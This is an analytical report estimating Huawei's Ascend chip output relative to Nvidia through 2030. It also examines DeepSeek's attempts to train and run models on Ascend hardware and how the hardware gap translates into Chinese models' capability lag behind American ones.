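| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

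The Wire China (2026) gives the 2025 share more exactly as 5.3 percent. In the median case, the share was under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent in 2027.

McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for 2025, although SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 three months earlier. IDC later counted about 812,000 shipments, close to his generous case. But he assumed all of them would be 910Cs, and many were single-die 910Bs. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, and Nvidia's output was as he assumed, Huawei's share was between 3.6 and 4.8 percent, depending on whose estimate of the mix is right. This is higher than his median case but doesn't change his conclusion that Huawei was far behind.

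Epoch has the most detailed estimate for 2026. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's 8-bit processing speed by the H100's. For the 910C, it uses 16-bit speed instead.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
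| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia chips | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful. Nvidia's total computing power is therefore about 26 times Huawei's, so Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Almost two-fifths of Huawei's total comes from the 910C, an older chip for which it still relies on foreign memory. Huawei will have to replace that computing power in 2027 before its total can grow.

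The share changes with the assumptions, but not by enough to make Huawei a close competitor. If customers receive none of the 950DTs by the end of the year, Huawei's deliveries will equal about 720,000 H100s, or 3.1 percent of Nvidia's output. If all Ascends fall as far short of their rated performance as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the effective share is about 3 percent. Measuring memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance would raise the share to between 5 and 6 percent. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent when measured by arithmetic performance.

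McGuire's figure for 2027 already needs revising because he assumed Huawei would make only 950s that year. A 960DT has twice the arithmetic rate of a 950, so 4 million of them would give Huawei about 4 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 2 percent. That is an upper limit, since Huawei will also make other chips and may not get enough memory for the 960DT.

He also forecast that if 3 million H200s were exported to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so these chips would have provided more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output, as estimated by Epoch. The condition wasn't met, because American officials approved fewer than 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, and many of those never reached the mainland.

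Nvidia disagrees with such assessments. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to "yield and scale competitive AI systems is a fact", and pointed to Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. Those models are evidence that Chinese chips are useful, but McGuire's argument was about how much computing power China can produce.

### Scenarios to 2030

Epoch's longer forecasts start from memory, which it expects to limit Huawei until about 2028. The ratio between the two companies' output is the ratio of the usable memory they can get, multiplied by the ratio of computing power they attach to each gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the ratios would be:

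$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 197 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 = 99$$

In Epoch's forecast, Nvidia's advantage in memory supply shrinks by a factor of almost seven in two years as CXMT expands and improves its yield. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory more than triples, because Epoch expects Nvidia to sell mainly Rubin Ultra in 2028. Nvidia's overall lead over Huawei therefore shrinks by only a factor of two.

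| Scenario | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The scenarios for 2028 assume that CXMT meets SemiAnalysis's expansion forecasts and that Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM, down from 75 percent in 2026, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. They also assume that Nvidia gets 44 percent of the world's HBM supply. The smuggling scenario is meant as a test of the limits rather than a prediction, since Epoch calculates that the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

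The 2028 baseline excludes accelerators that don't use HBM, because Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it would keep making them after the 950PR. The 960PR's specifications suggest that it doesn't use HBM either, since its bandwidth is a quarter of the 960DT's and only 50 percent higher than the 950PR's. If it does use slower memory, a million 960PRs would add about a million H100-equivalents, doubling Huawei's output in the baseline. That would still be only about 2 percent of Nvidia's output, and Huawei would need enough working dies from SMIC to make them.

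For 2030, Epoch assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month, more than outside estimates of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with four times the 960DT's arithmetic rate and 384 gigabytes of memory. The result depends heavily on the memory per chip, since halving it would let the same supply equip twice as many chips. But Epoch compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output in those two years, Huawei's share would be 6 to 9 percent.

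Forecasts of sales are much more favourable to Chinese chipmakers. Reporter.gr cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion in 2030 and that domestic companies will have 86 percent of it, up from less than half in 2025. This is plausible, given that Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments and Huawei can't meet demand. It is also compatible with Epoch's forecast, because Chinese companies could supply nearly all of their home market while producing a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia produces.

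## Training and running Chinese models on Ascend chips

Estimates of Huawei's computing power count what its chips could do at full speed. Developers get only part of that, and they first have to make their software work on Ascend. DeepSeek has had more success running models on Ascend than training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Its new flagship model, V4, released in April 2026, ran on Ascend from the day of release. By September DeepSeek was reportedly planning one of the largest known Ascend clusters, which it did not intend to use for training.

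### Why training is harder to move

Running a finished model, called inference, takes only a small group of chips per copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each, so a copy takes up less than a terabyte and would fit in the memory of eight Ascend 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each. Operators usually spread a copy over more chips to serve more people at once, but if one group fails, the groups running other copies keep working.

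In training, thousands of chips spend weeks adjusting one set of weights together. Each chip does part of the work and must exchange results with others before the next step can begin. The slowest chip therefore limits the speed of the whole run, and a broken one can stop the run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. If each chip ran for an average of 50,000 hours between failures, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every five hours.

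Training can also go wrong when no equipment has failed. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes "notable instability challenges", including sudden jumps in the model's error. The company traced these to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers would also have to rule out bugs in newly written software.

Nvidia's platform for programming its chips is called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, lists CANN's main parts as a runtime, a library of ready-made operations, a compiler and a library for communication between chips. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a general framework, and an add-on translates PyTorch's operations into CANN's, so an ordinary model may need few changes. But leading developers also write their own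 kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip, and they have to rewrite these for Ascend because its cores are organised differently from Nvidia's.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used eight Ascend 910Bs to train an already trained Huawei model with 7 billion parameters to reason more briefly. This required switching off a PyTorch feature that makes models run faster, not splitting the model across chips, and changing the model's code to suit the inference software. The resulting model gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. Such changes are a nuisance on one server, but when training uses thousands of chips, an operation that runs slowly on Ascend holds up the entire cluster.

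### The failed attempt to train R2

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to the Financial Times report *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2, on Ascend. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference. Even with Huawei engineers on site, the team could not complete a successful training run on Ascend, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

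Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reported the same story, but both relied on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm it independently.

Two months earlier, The Information had reported other reasons for R2's delay. According to TechNode (2025), it said that American restrictions had left DeepSeek short of Nvidia's H20 chips and that the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model. DeepSeek had reportedly used 50,000 Nvidia chips for R1, including 30,000 H20s. Both accounts could be true, because a shortage of Nvidia chips would have given DeepSeek another reason to try Ascend. But the Financial Times' sources called the Ascend problems the main reason for the delay, and The Information's sources did not mention them. The evidence for the failed run is fairly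 good, but it is less clear how much of the delay the failure caused.

"Failed to train" could mean that the chips broke down too often, that the calculations were unstable, or that the software was too slow to be worth using. A newer chip might fix some of these problems, but others would need years of work on CANN.

### What DeepSeek claims about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and Chinese media presented it as a turning point. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) noted that DeepSeek's technical report had for the first time placed Nvidia and Ascend chips "within the same hardware validation framework".

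The claim in the technical report is much narrower. DeepSeek says it validated one technique, a way of spreading experts over many chips, on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend processors. It doesn't say which Ascend chip it used, or how many. An expert layer works in four stages:

1. The system sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts.
2. Those chips carry out a first set of multiplications.
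3. They carry out a second set.
4. The system sends the results back and combines them.

DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips calculate for one wave, they are already receiving the tokens for the next and returning results from the last. The calculation can hide all the communication if

$$\frac{C}{B} \le 2d = 6{,}144$$

where C is the chip's arithmetic rate in operations per second, B is its network bandwidth in bytes per second and d is the width of each expert, 3,072 in V4-Pro. The limit comes from dividing the operations each expert performs on a token by the bytes that the token's journey takes. An Ascend 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix system performs 0.78 PFLOPS and sends 0.4 terabytes a second, which gives a ratio of about 1,950. On paper it has three times the bandwidth it needs for this part of the work.

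DeepSeek reports that the technique made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing methods, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases that need quick responses. It gives no separate figures for Ascend and published only the CUDA version of the code. Some of the faster cases were rollouts, in which a model writes answers during reinforcement learning. Rollouts are broadly part of training, but the chips are only running the model, and DeepSeek doesn't say it used Ascend for V4's own rollouts.

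In the pre-training section, DeepSeek describes how V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens of text and code but doesn't name any hardware. Other passages point to Nvidia. DeepSeek calls the machines it used for rollouts "our GPU cluster", although it calls Ascend chips NPUs. It checked its kernels against hand-written CUDA versions, and one of its attention kernels depends on a memory-sharing feature described in Nvidia's programming guide. DeepSeek could have done some of the pre-training on Ascend without saying so, but nothing in the report suggests that it did.

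DeepSeek also had a reason to stay with Nvidia because its training software does much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C does not support. The 910C's fast 8-bit mode works only on integers. An Nvidia H100 working in FP8 is about 2.5 times as fast as a 910C working at 16 bits. The newer Ascend 950 supports FP8. In August 2025 DeepSeek said that the format of its V3.1 model was meant for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips" (Fortune, 2025). If DeepSeek meant Huawei's chips, its timing was about right, since the 950PR went into mass production seven months later.

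### Further training of V4 on the 910C

A team outside both companies has since published measurements of V4 training on Ascend. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute fine-tuned all the weights of the finished V4-Pro on CloudMatrix systems to make it better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four sets of these problems rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent.

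The more important result for Huawei is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into useful work:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{6\,N\,r}{n\,C}$$

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, r is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, n is the number of chips and C is each chip's peak number of operations per second. The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight to produce an output and four to work out how the weights should change.

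With the open-source recipe available for V4, the institute got 11.67 percent. After reorganising the work among the chips and rewriting slow kernels, it got 34.22 percent. A profile taken with a baseline setup shows where much of the time went:

| Communication during training | Share of device time |
|---|---|
| Combining results where chips share a layer or divide the data | 25.2% |
| Passing results from one group of layers to the next | 19.2% |
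| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2% |

The chips spent more than half their time on communication, but traffic between experts was a small part of that. DeepSeek's technique, the only part of V4 the company says it validated on Ascend, deals with this traffic, which the chips were already handling fairly well.

V4's attention mechanism was another problem. It picks out the relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every part with every other, which reduces the arithmetic but makes the chip fetch data from scattered places. The attention kernels took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication and left the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle, while ordinary matrix multiplications kept the matrix units busy more than 90 percent of the time. A design that is efficient on Nvidia's chips can therefore run inefficiently on Ascend until someone rewrites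 the kernels.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what pre-training V4-Pro on Ascend would take. The model uses 49 billion weights per token, so training on 33 trillion tokens requires about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. With 10,000 910Cs, this would take about 42 days at 34 percent utilisation, or about 123 days at the original 12 percent. These estimates leave out breakdowns and attention computation, and a larger cluster might not reach the same utilisation. But they suggest that in 2026 a Chinese company with enough 910Cs and good engineers could train a model of this size in a reasonable time. The institute, however, started from a finished model, so it did not have to keep training stable from random weights through trillions of tokens.

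### Models their makers say they trained on Ascend

Huawei says it has trained large models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra*, a 2025 paper by its researchers, describes a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips at more than 50 percent utilisation. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, published a month later, describes a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation, and reports results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1.

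The first Pangu model is smaller than V4-Pro but uses all its weights for every token. Its training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 10 percent more than V4-Pro's. If Huawei's account is accurate, Ascend chips had completed a training run of that size four months before the Financial Times reported DeepSeek's failure.

The two reports differ partly because Huawei's engineers write CANN and could design Pangu around the strengths of their own chips, while DeepSeek had built its software around Nvidia's. A model without a mixture-of-experts design, like the first Pangu, also needs simpler communication between chips.

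Other Chinese developers make similar claims. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend, and the speech technology company iFlytek says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model on Chinese hardware. The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. The article doesn't name the chipmaker, so the chips may not have been Ascends.

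| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips | Utilisation | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters | Training from scratch | 8,192 Ascends | Over 50% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Training from scratch | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | Huawei |
| Meituan's model | Training | 50,000, maker not named | – | Meituan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | Further training of a finished model | 910Cs | 34% | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
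| Pangu-Embedded, 7 billion | Further training of a finished model | Eight 910Bs | – | *Your Models Have Thought Enough* |

All the reports of training from scratch in this table come from the companies that did the training, and one of them, Huawei, also sells the chips. Once a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check how good the model is, but they can't tell from the weights which chips it was trained on. The outside researchers worked with models that had already been trained. Huawei's claims are plausible because the institute's 34 percent utilisation is close to what Huawei reported for its own large mixture-of-experts model. Better evidence would be a detailed account of a full training run by a leading developer that doesn't sell chips, including how often the run stopped and why.

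### Running V4, and the plan for Inner Mongolia

The evidence on inference is much stronger. TrendForce reported that three generations of Ascend systems, as well as chips from Cambricon, could run both versions of V4 from launch day. It added that previously only Nvidia chips could run a new model at launch, and that other chipmakers were usually months late. SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had "described and demonstrated" launch-day performance, while Nvidia's own inference software did not work well with V4 and AMD's had trouble in the first days.

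However, Huawei had a head start. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, contrary to the usual practice. Launch-day support also doesn't show how fast or cheap a chip is. The field study found that vLLM, the main open-source program for serving models, needs a separate Ascend version that rewrites large parts of it and has only some of the features available with CUDA. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further short of their specifications in use than Nvidia's do, because CANN is far less mature.

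In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes the information to people familiar with the plan. Inc. Russia writes that DeepSeek announced the plan, but Hardwareluxx, a German hardware site, says neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed it.

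According to Outlook Business' summary of the Bloomberg report, the chips are mainly for running models, and DeepSeek has no current plan to train on them. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and running models. Lack of computing power can't explain DeepSeek's choice. If all 160,000 chips could work together at the utilisation the Shenzhen institute reached, they would do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's pre-training in about two days. No one has shown that Ascends can work together on that scale, but a tenth of them would need only about three weeks. DeepSeek may doubt the chips' reliability, not want to rewrite its training software, or need the capacity to serve its users.

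The plan also depends on Huawei's supply. Bloomberg put 2026 output of the 950DT in the low hundreds of thousands, consistent with Epoch's estimate of 320,000. DeepSeek's order would take half of the output Epoch estimates, and Huawei has other customers, so delivery could take more than a year. The plan shows what DeepSeek wants to use Ascend for, but it is not yet evidence that Ascend can do it at that scale.

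### Predictions and the record

When V4 came out, unnamed industry analysts cited in EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* said that its work with Ascend marked the end of the Chinese AI industry's reliance on foreign chips. They were wrong about training, at least in the months that followed. Inc. Russia reported in September that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained on Nvidia chips and used Chinese chips mainly for inference. The analysts were closer on inference, since a developer could now run a leading Chinese model without Nvidia chips. But Huawei could not meet demand, so many companies would still have needed Nvidia.

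Pessimists could also read too much into the record. Olcott and Wu wrote only that R2's failure showed "the limits" of Beijing's effort to replace American technology. The Pangu papers were evidence against the stronger claim that Ascend could not train large models, as was the 34 percent utilisation on V4-Pro a year later. Patel and colleagues' 2025 view that accelerators with slower memory were unsuitable for leading models now looks weaker too. Huawei's 950 line supported V4 from the first day, when the 950PR was the only version in mass production. It is still unclear whether the 950PR can serve such models cheaply to large numbers of people.

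In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's chips and used Huawei's for inference. Huawei's chips and software improved over the following year, but as far as outsiders can tell, DeepSeek still divided the work this way in late 2026.

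## How much of the hardware lag appears in Chinese models

If Chinese developers have fewer and weaker chips than American developers, their models should come out later or be less capable. The controls on AI chips depend on this prediction, and experts in China accepted the premise early. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, quoted by Allen, summed it up as "No chip, no AI".

The title of Allen's October 2022 paper on the new rules, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, suggests that China would fall behind, but not by how many months. In December 2025 he made the milder claim that the controls had "contributed significantly" to America's continued lead. He thought that without them, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China.

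After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, stock markets fell and some commentators concluded that chips no longer mattered. R1 was close behind OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But DeepSeek still needed Nvidia chips to train R1, and a method that saves computing power is also useful to a company that has ten times as much of it.

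Statements from Washington in June 2025, reported by Swarajya, put Chinese models months behind and Chinese chips one to two years behind. The chip lag was actually three to four years, so the difference between the two lags was larger than the statements implied.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, uses its own set of benchmarks. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison in July 2026 that covers only cyber tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*.

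Some of these measurements compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through a service.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
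| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Two open Chinese models and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

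CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty, and it finds the values that best fit all the results. It then rescales capability so that 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro's results were similar to those of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

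CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about earlier Chinese models. Its parent body, NIST, reported that in CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, they trailed the best American ones. CAISI (2025) then found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still trailed the best American ones.

AISI's figures come from 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by this measure the lag shrank. The lag was somewhat longer in extended exercises on simulated networks.

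### What the measurements could hide

The lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models are separate measures. Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, while Chinese models averaged seven months behind over nearly the same period. This is probably partly because American companies, above all Meta, also published open models. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service, so it counts as Chinese but not open. Most leading Chinese models are open, so the two comparisons often give similar results. But if Moonshot stopped publishing its models, open models could fall further behind even though China had lost no capability.

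The figure of four months for early 2026 also depends on a generous rule. Edwards and Emberson, who made the estimate for Epoch AI, recalculated every score on repeated random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Measured that way, the lag is close to CAISI's estimate.

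Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looks about two months behind. CAISI had settled on its benchmarks before it saw any results, and V4 Pro's performance varied greatly among them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 90% |
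| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cyber challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro did much worse on the two non-public sets, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to public tests. But it did even worse on the cyber challenges, which come from a public platform, so tuning can't explain everything. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that DeepSeek chose favourable benchmarks rather than reporting false results.

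American developers inflate their scores too. A small research project, SPAR (2026), compared 194 developer-reported results with independent tests of the same models. The developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Chinese and American developers may still differ in which benchmarks they choose to report. The project also found that the measured gap between the two countries' models varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

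Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, trails American models differ widely. The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that its published results seemed to match those of American models released 7 to 49 days earlier, but doubted that those results measured the right things. In a joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of the model's cyber ability rests on this one benchmark of 41 tasks. Even so, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a lag of a few weeks.

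All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Epoch points out that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released a matching one as soon as it was ready, the published lag would be three months too short.

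### From a compute shortfall to months

A simple calculation shows how a lag of years in chips can become a lag of months in models. Effective training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose the leading developers increase it by a factor of g every year, and a follower always has S times less. The follower reaches each level later by

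$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

years. If the leaders use five times as much arithmetic each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, then g is 15. A tenfold shortfall would then put the follower ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes considerably with them:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Threefold shortfall | Tenfold shortfall | 26-fold shortfall |
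|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 15-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 30-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |

The 26-fold column corresponds to the difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's total output in 2026. It would apply if American developers had only Nvidia's new chips and Chinese developers had only Huawei's, but both have other chips.

A given shortfall in compute corresponds to a shorter lag in models than in chips, because developers also buy more chips and write better algorithms, so their effective compute grows much faster than chips improve. The B300's 6.75-fold advantage over Huawei's Ascend 950 in arithmetic equals 3.9 years of progress in chips. In the formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a shortfall of the same size equals only eight and a half months.

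A tenfold shortfall in computing power is realistic for some Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance probably have a smaller shortfall.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, CAISI's eight-month lag would correspond to a sixfold shortfall in effective compute. A developer with a tenth of its rivals' chips would then only need to make up a factor of about 1.6 by other means. If growth is fivefold a year, the same lag corresponds to a threefold shortfall, and the developer would need to make up a factor of 3.4. The calculation also assumes that effective compute alone determines a model's capability. Even with equal computing power, a follower could fall behind because of weaker data or a bad design decision.

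### Foreign chips

Chinese developers have had access to many more chips than China makes. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections to other chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. The October 2023 rules stopped those sales, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told a Chinese interviewer that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Allen takes this as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that penalty would equal a lag of three to six months.

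Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that controlled chips were 23.6 times as fast as uncontrolled ones and that proposed changes to the rules could reduce the ratio to 3.54. For developers with equal numbers of chips, this would shorten the lag from 14 months to under six. But the H200s that American officials approved for China have mostly not reached the mainland.

Chinese developers have good reason to keep their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will train on domestic chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones. DeepSeek has so far divided its work roughly this way.

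Smuggling adds to the supply, but nobody publishes a count of smuggled chips. Even a modest number could matter for training. A hypothetical 100,000 smuggled H100s would provide only about a ninth of the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, but they could perform the computation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in about three days if they ran at 40 percent of their peak rate.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress has estimated that these supply 24 percent of China's AI computing power. If that is right, losing all of them would increase the shortfall by a factor of about 1.3. With 15-fold growth, that would add little more than a month to the lag. The effect would be much larger for a developer that did most of its training on rented chips.

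The first reports since Washington tightened its rules on rented chips suggest that access to those chips matters for at least one company. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now had spare capacity. If both reports are right, the rules are keeping Chinese customers away from chips that nobody else is using. But existing providers have until February 2027 to comply, so it is too early to measure the full effect.

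A developer can also concentrate its scarce chips on a few training runs. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Ten thousand chips as fast as the H100, running at 40 percent of their peak rate, could do this in about 12 days. China can therefore be very short of chips overall while its best-supplied companies have enough to train a strong model.

Suppose an American developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 for its final training run and 90 for experiments. A Chinese developer has 10 units and uses 4 for its final run and 6 for experiments. It has a tenth of the computing power overall but two-fifths as much for the final run, which reduces the expected lag from ten months to four, assuming 15-fold annual growth. But it has only a fifteenth as much for experiments, so it will find fewer improvements of its own and depend more on other people's.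 Epoch's figures suggest that developers can't move very much computing power from experiments to final runs, because MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more for experiments.

### Efficiency, copying and distillation

Epoch's estimates show how weak the link between training arithmetic and capability can be. The figures marked as speculative could be badly wrong.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
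|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4 and scored almost 11 points higher. Much of this improvement came from two years of progress available to everyone. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored only slightly below xAI's Grok 4, which seems to have used more than a hundred times as much compute. That ratio reflects Grok 4's inefficiency as much as the quality of Moonshot's methods, since GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 with far less compute.

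Chinese developers have contributed methods that save computing resources. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores a group of answers against one another, which avoids training a second model as a judge. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to look for such savings.

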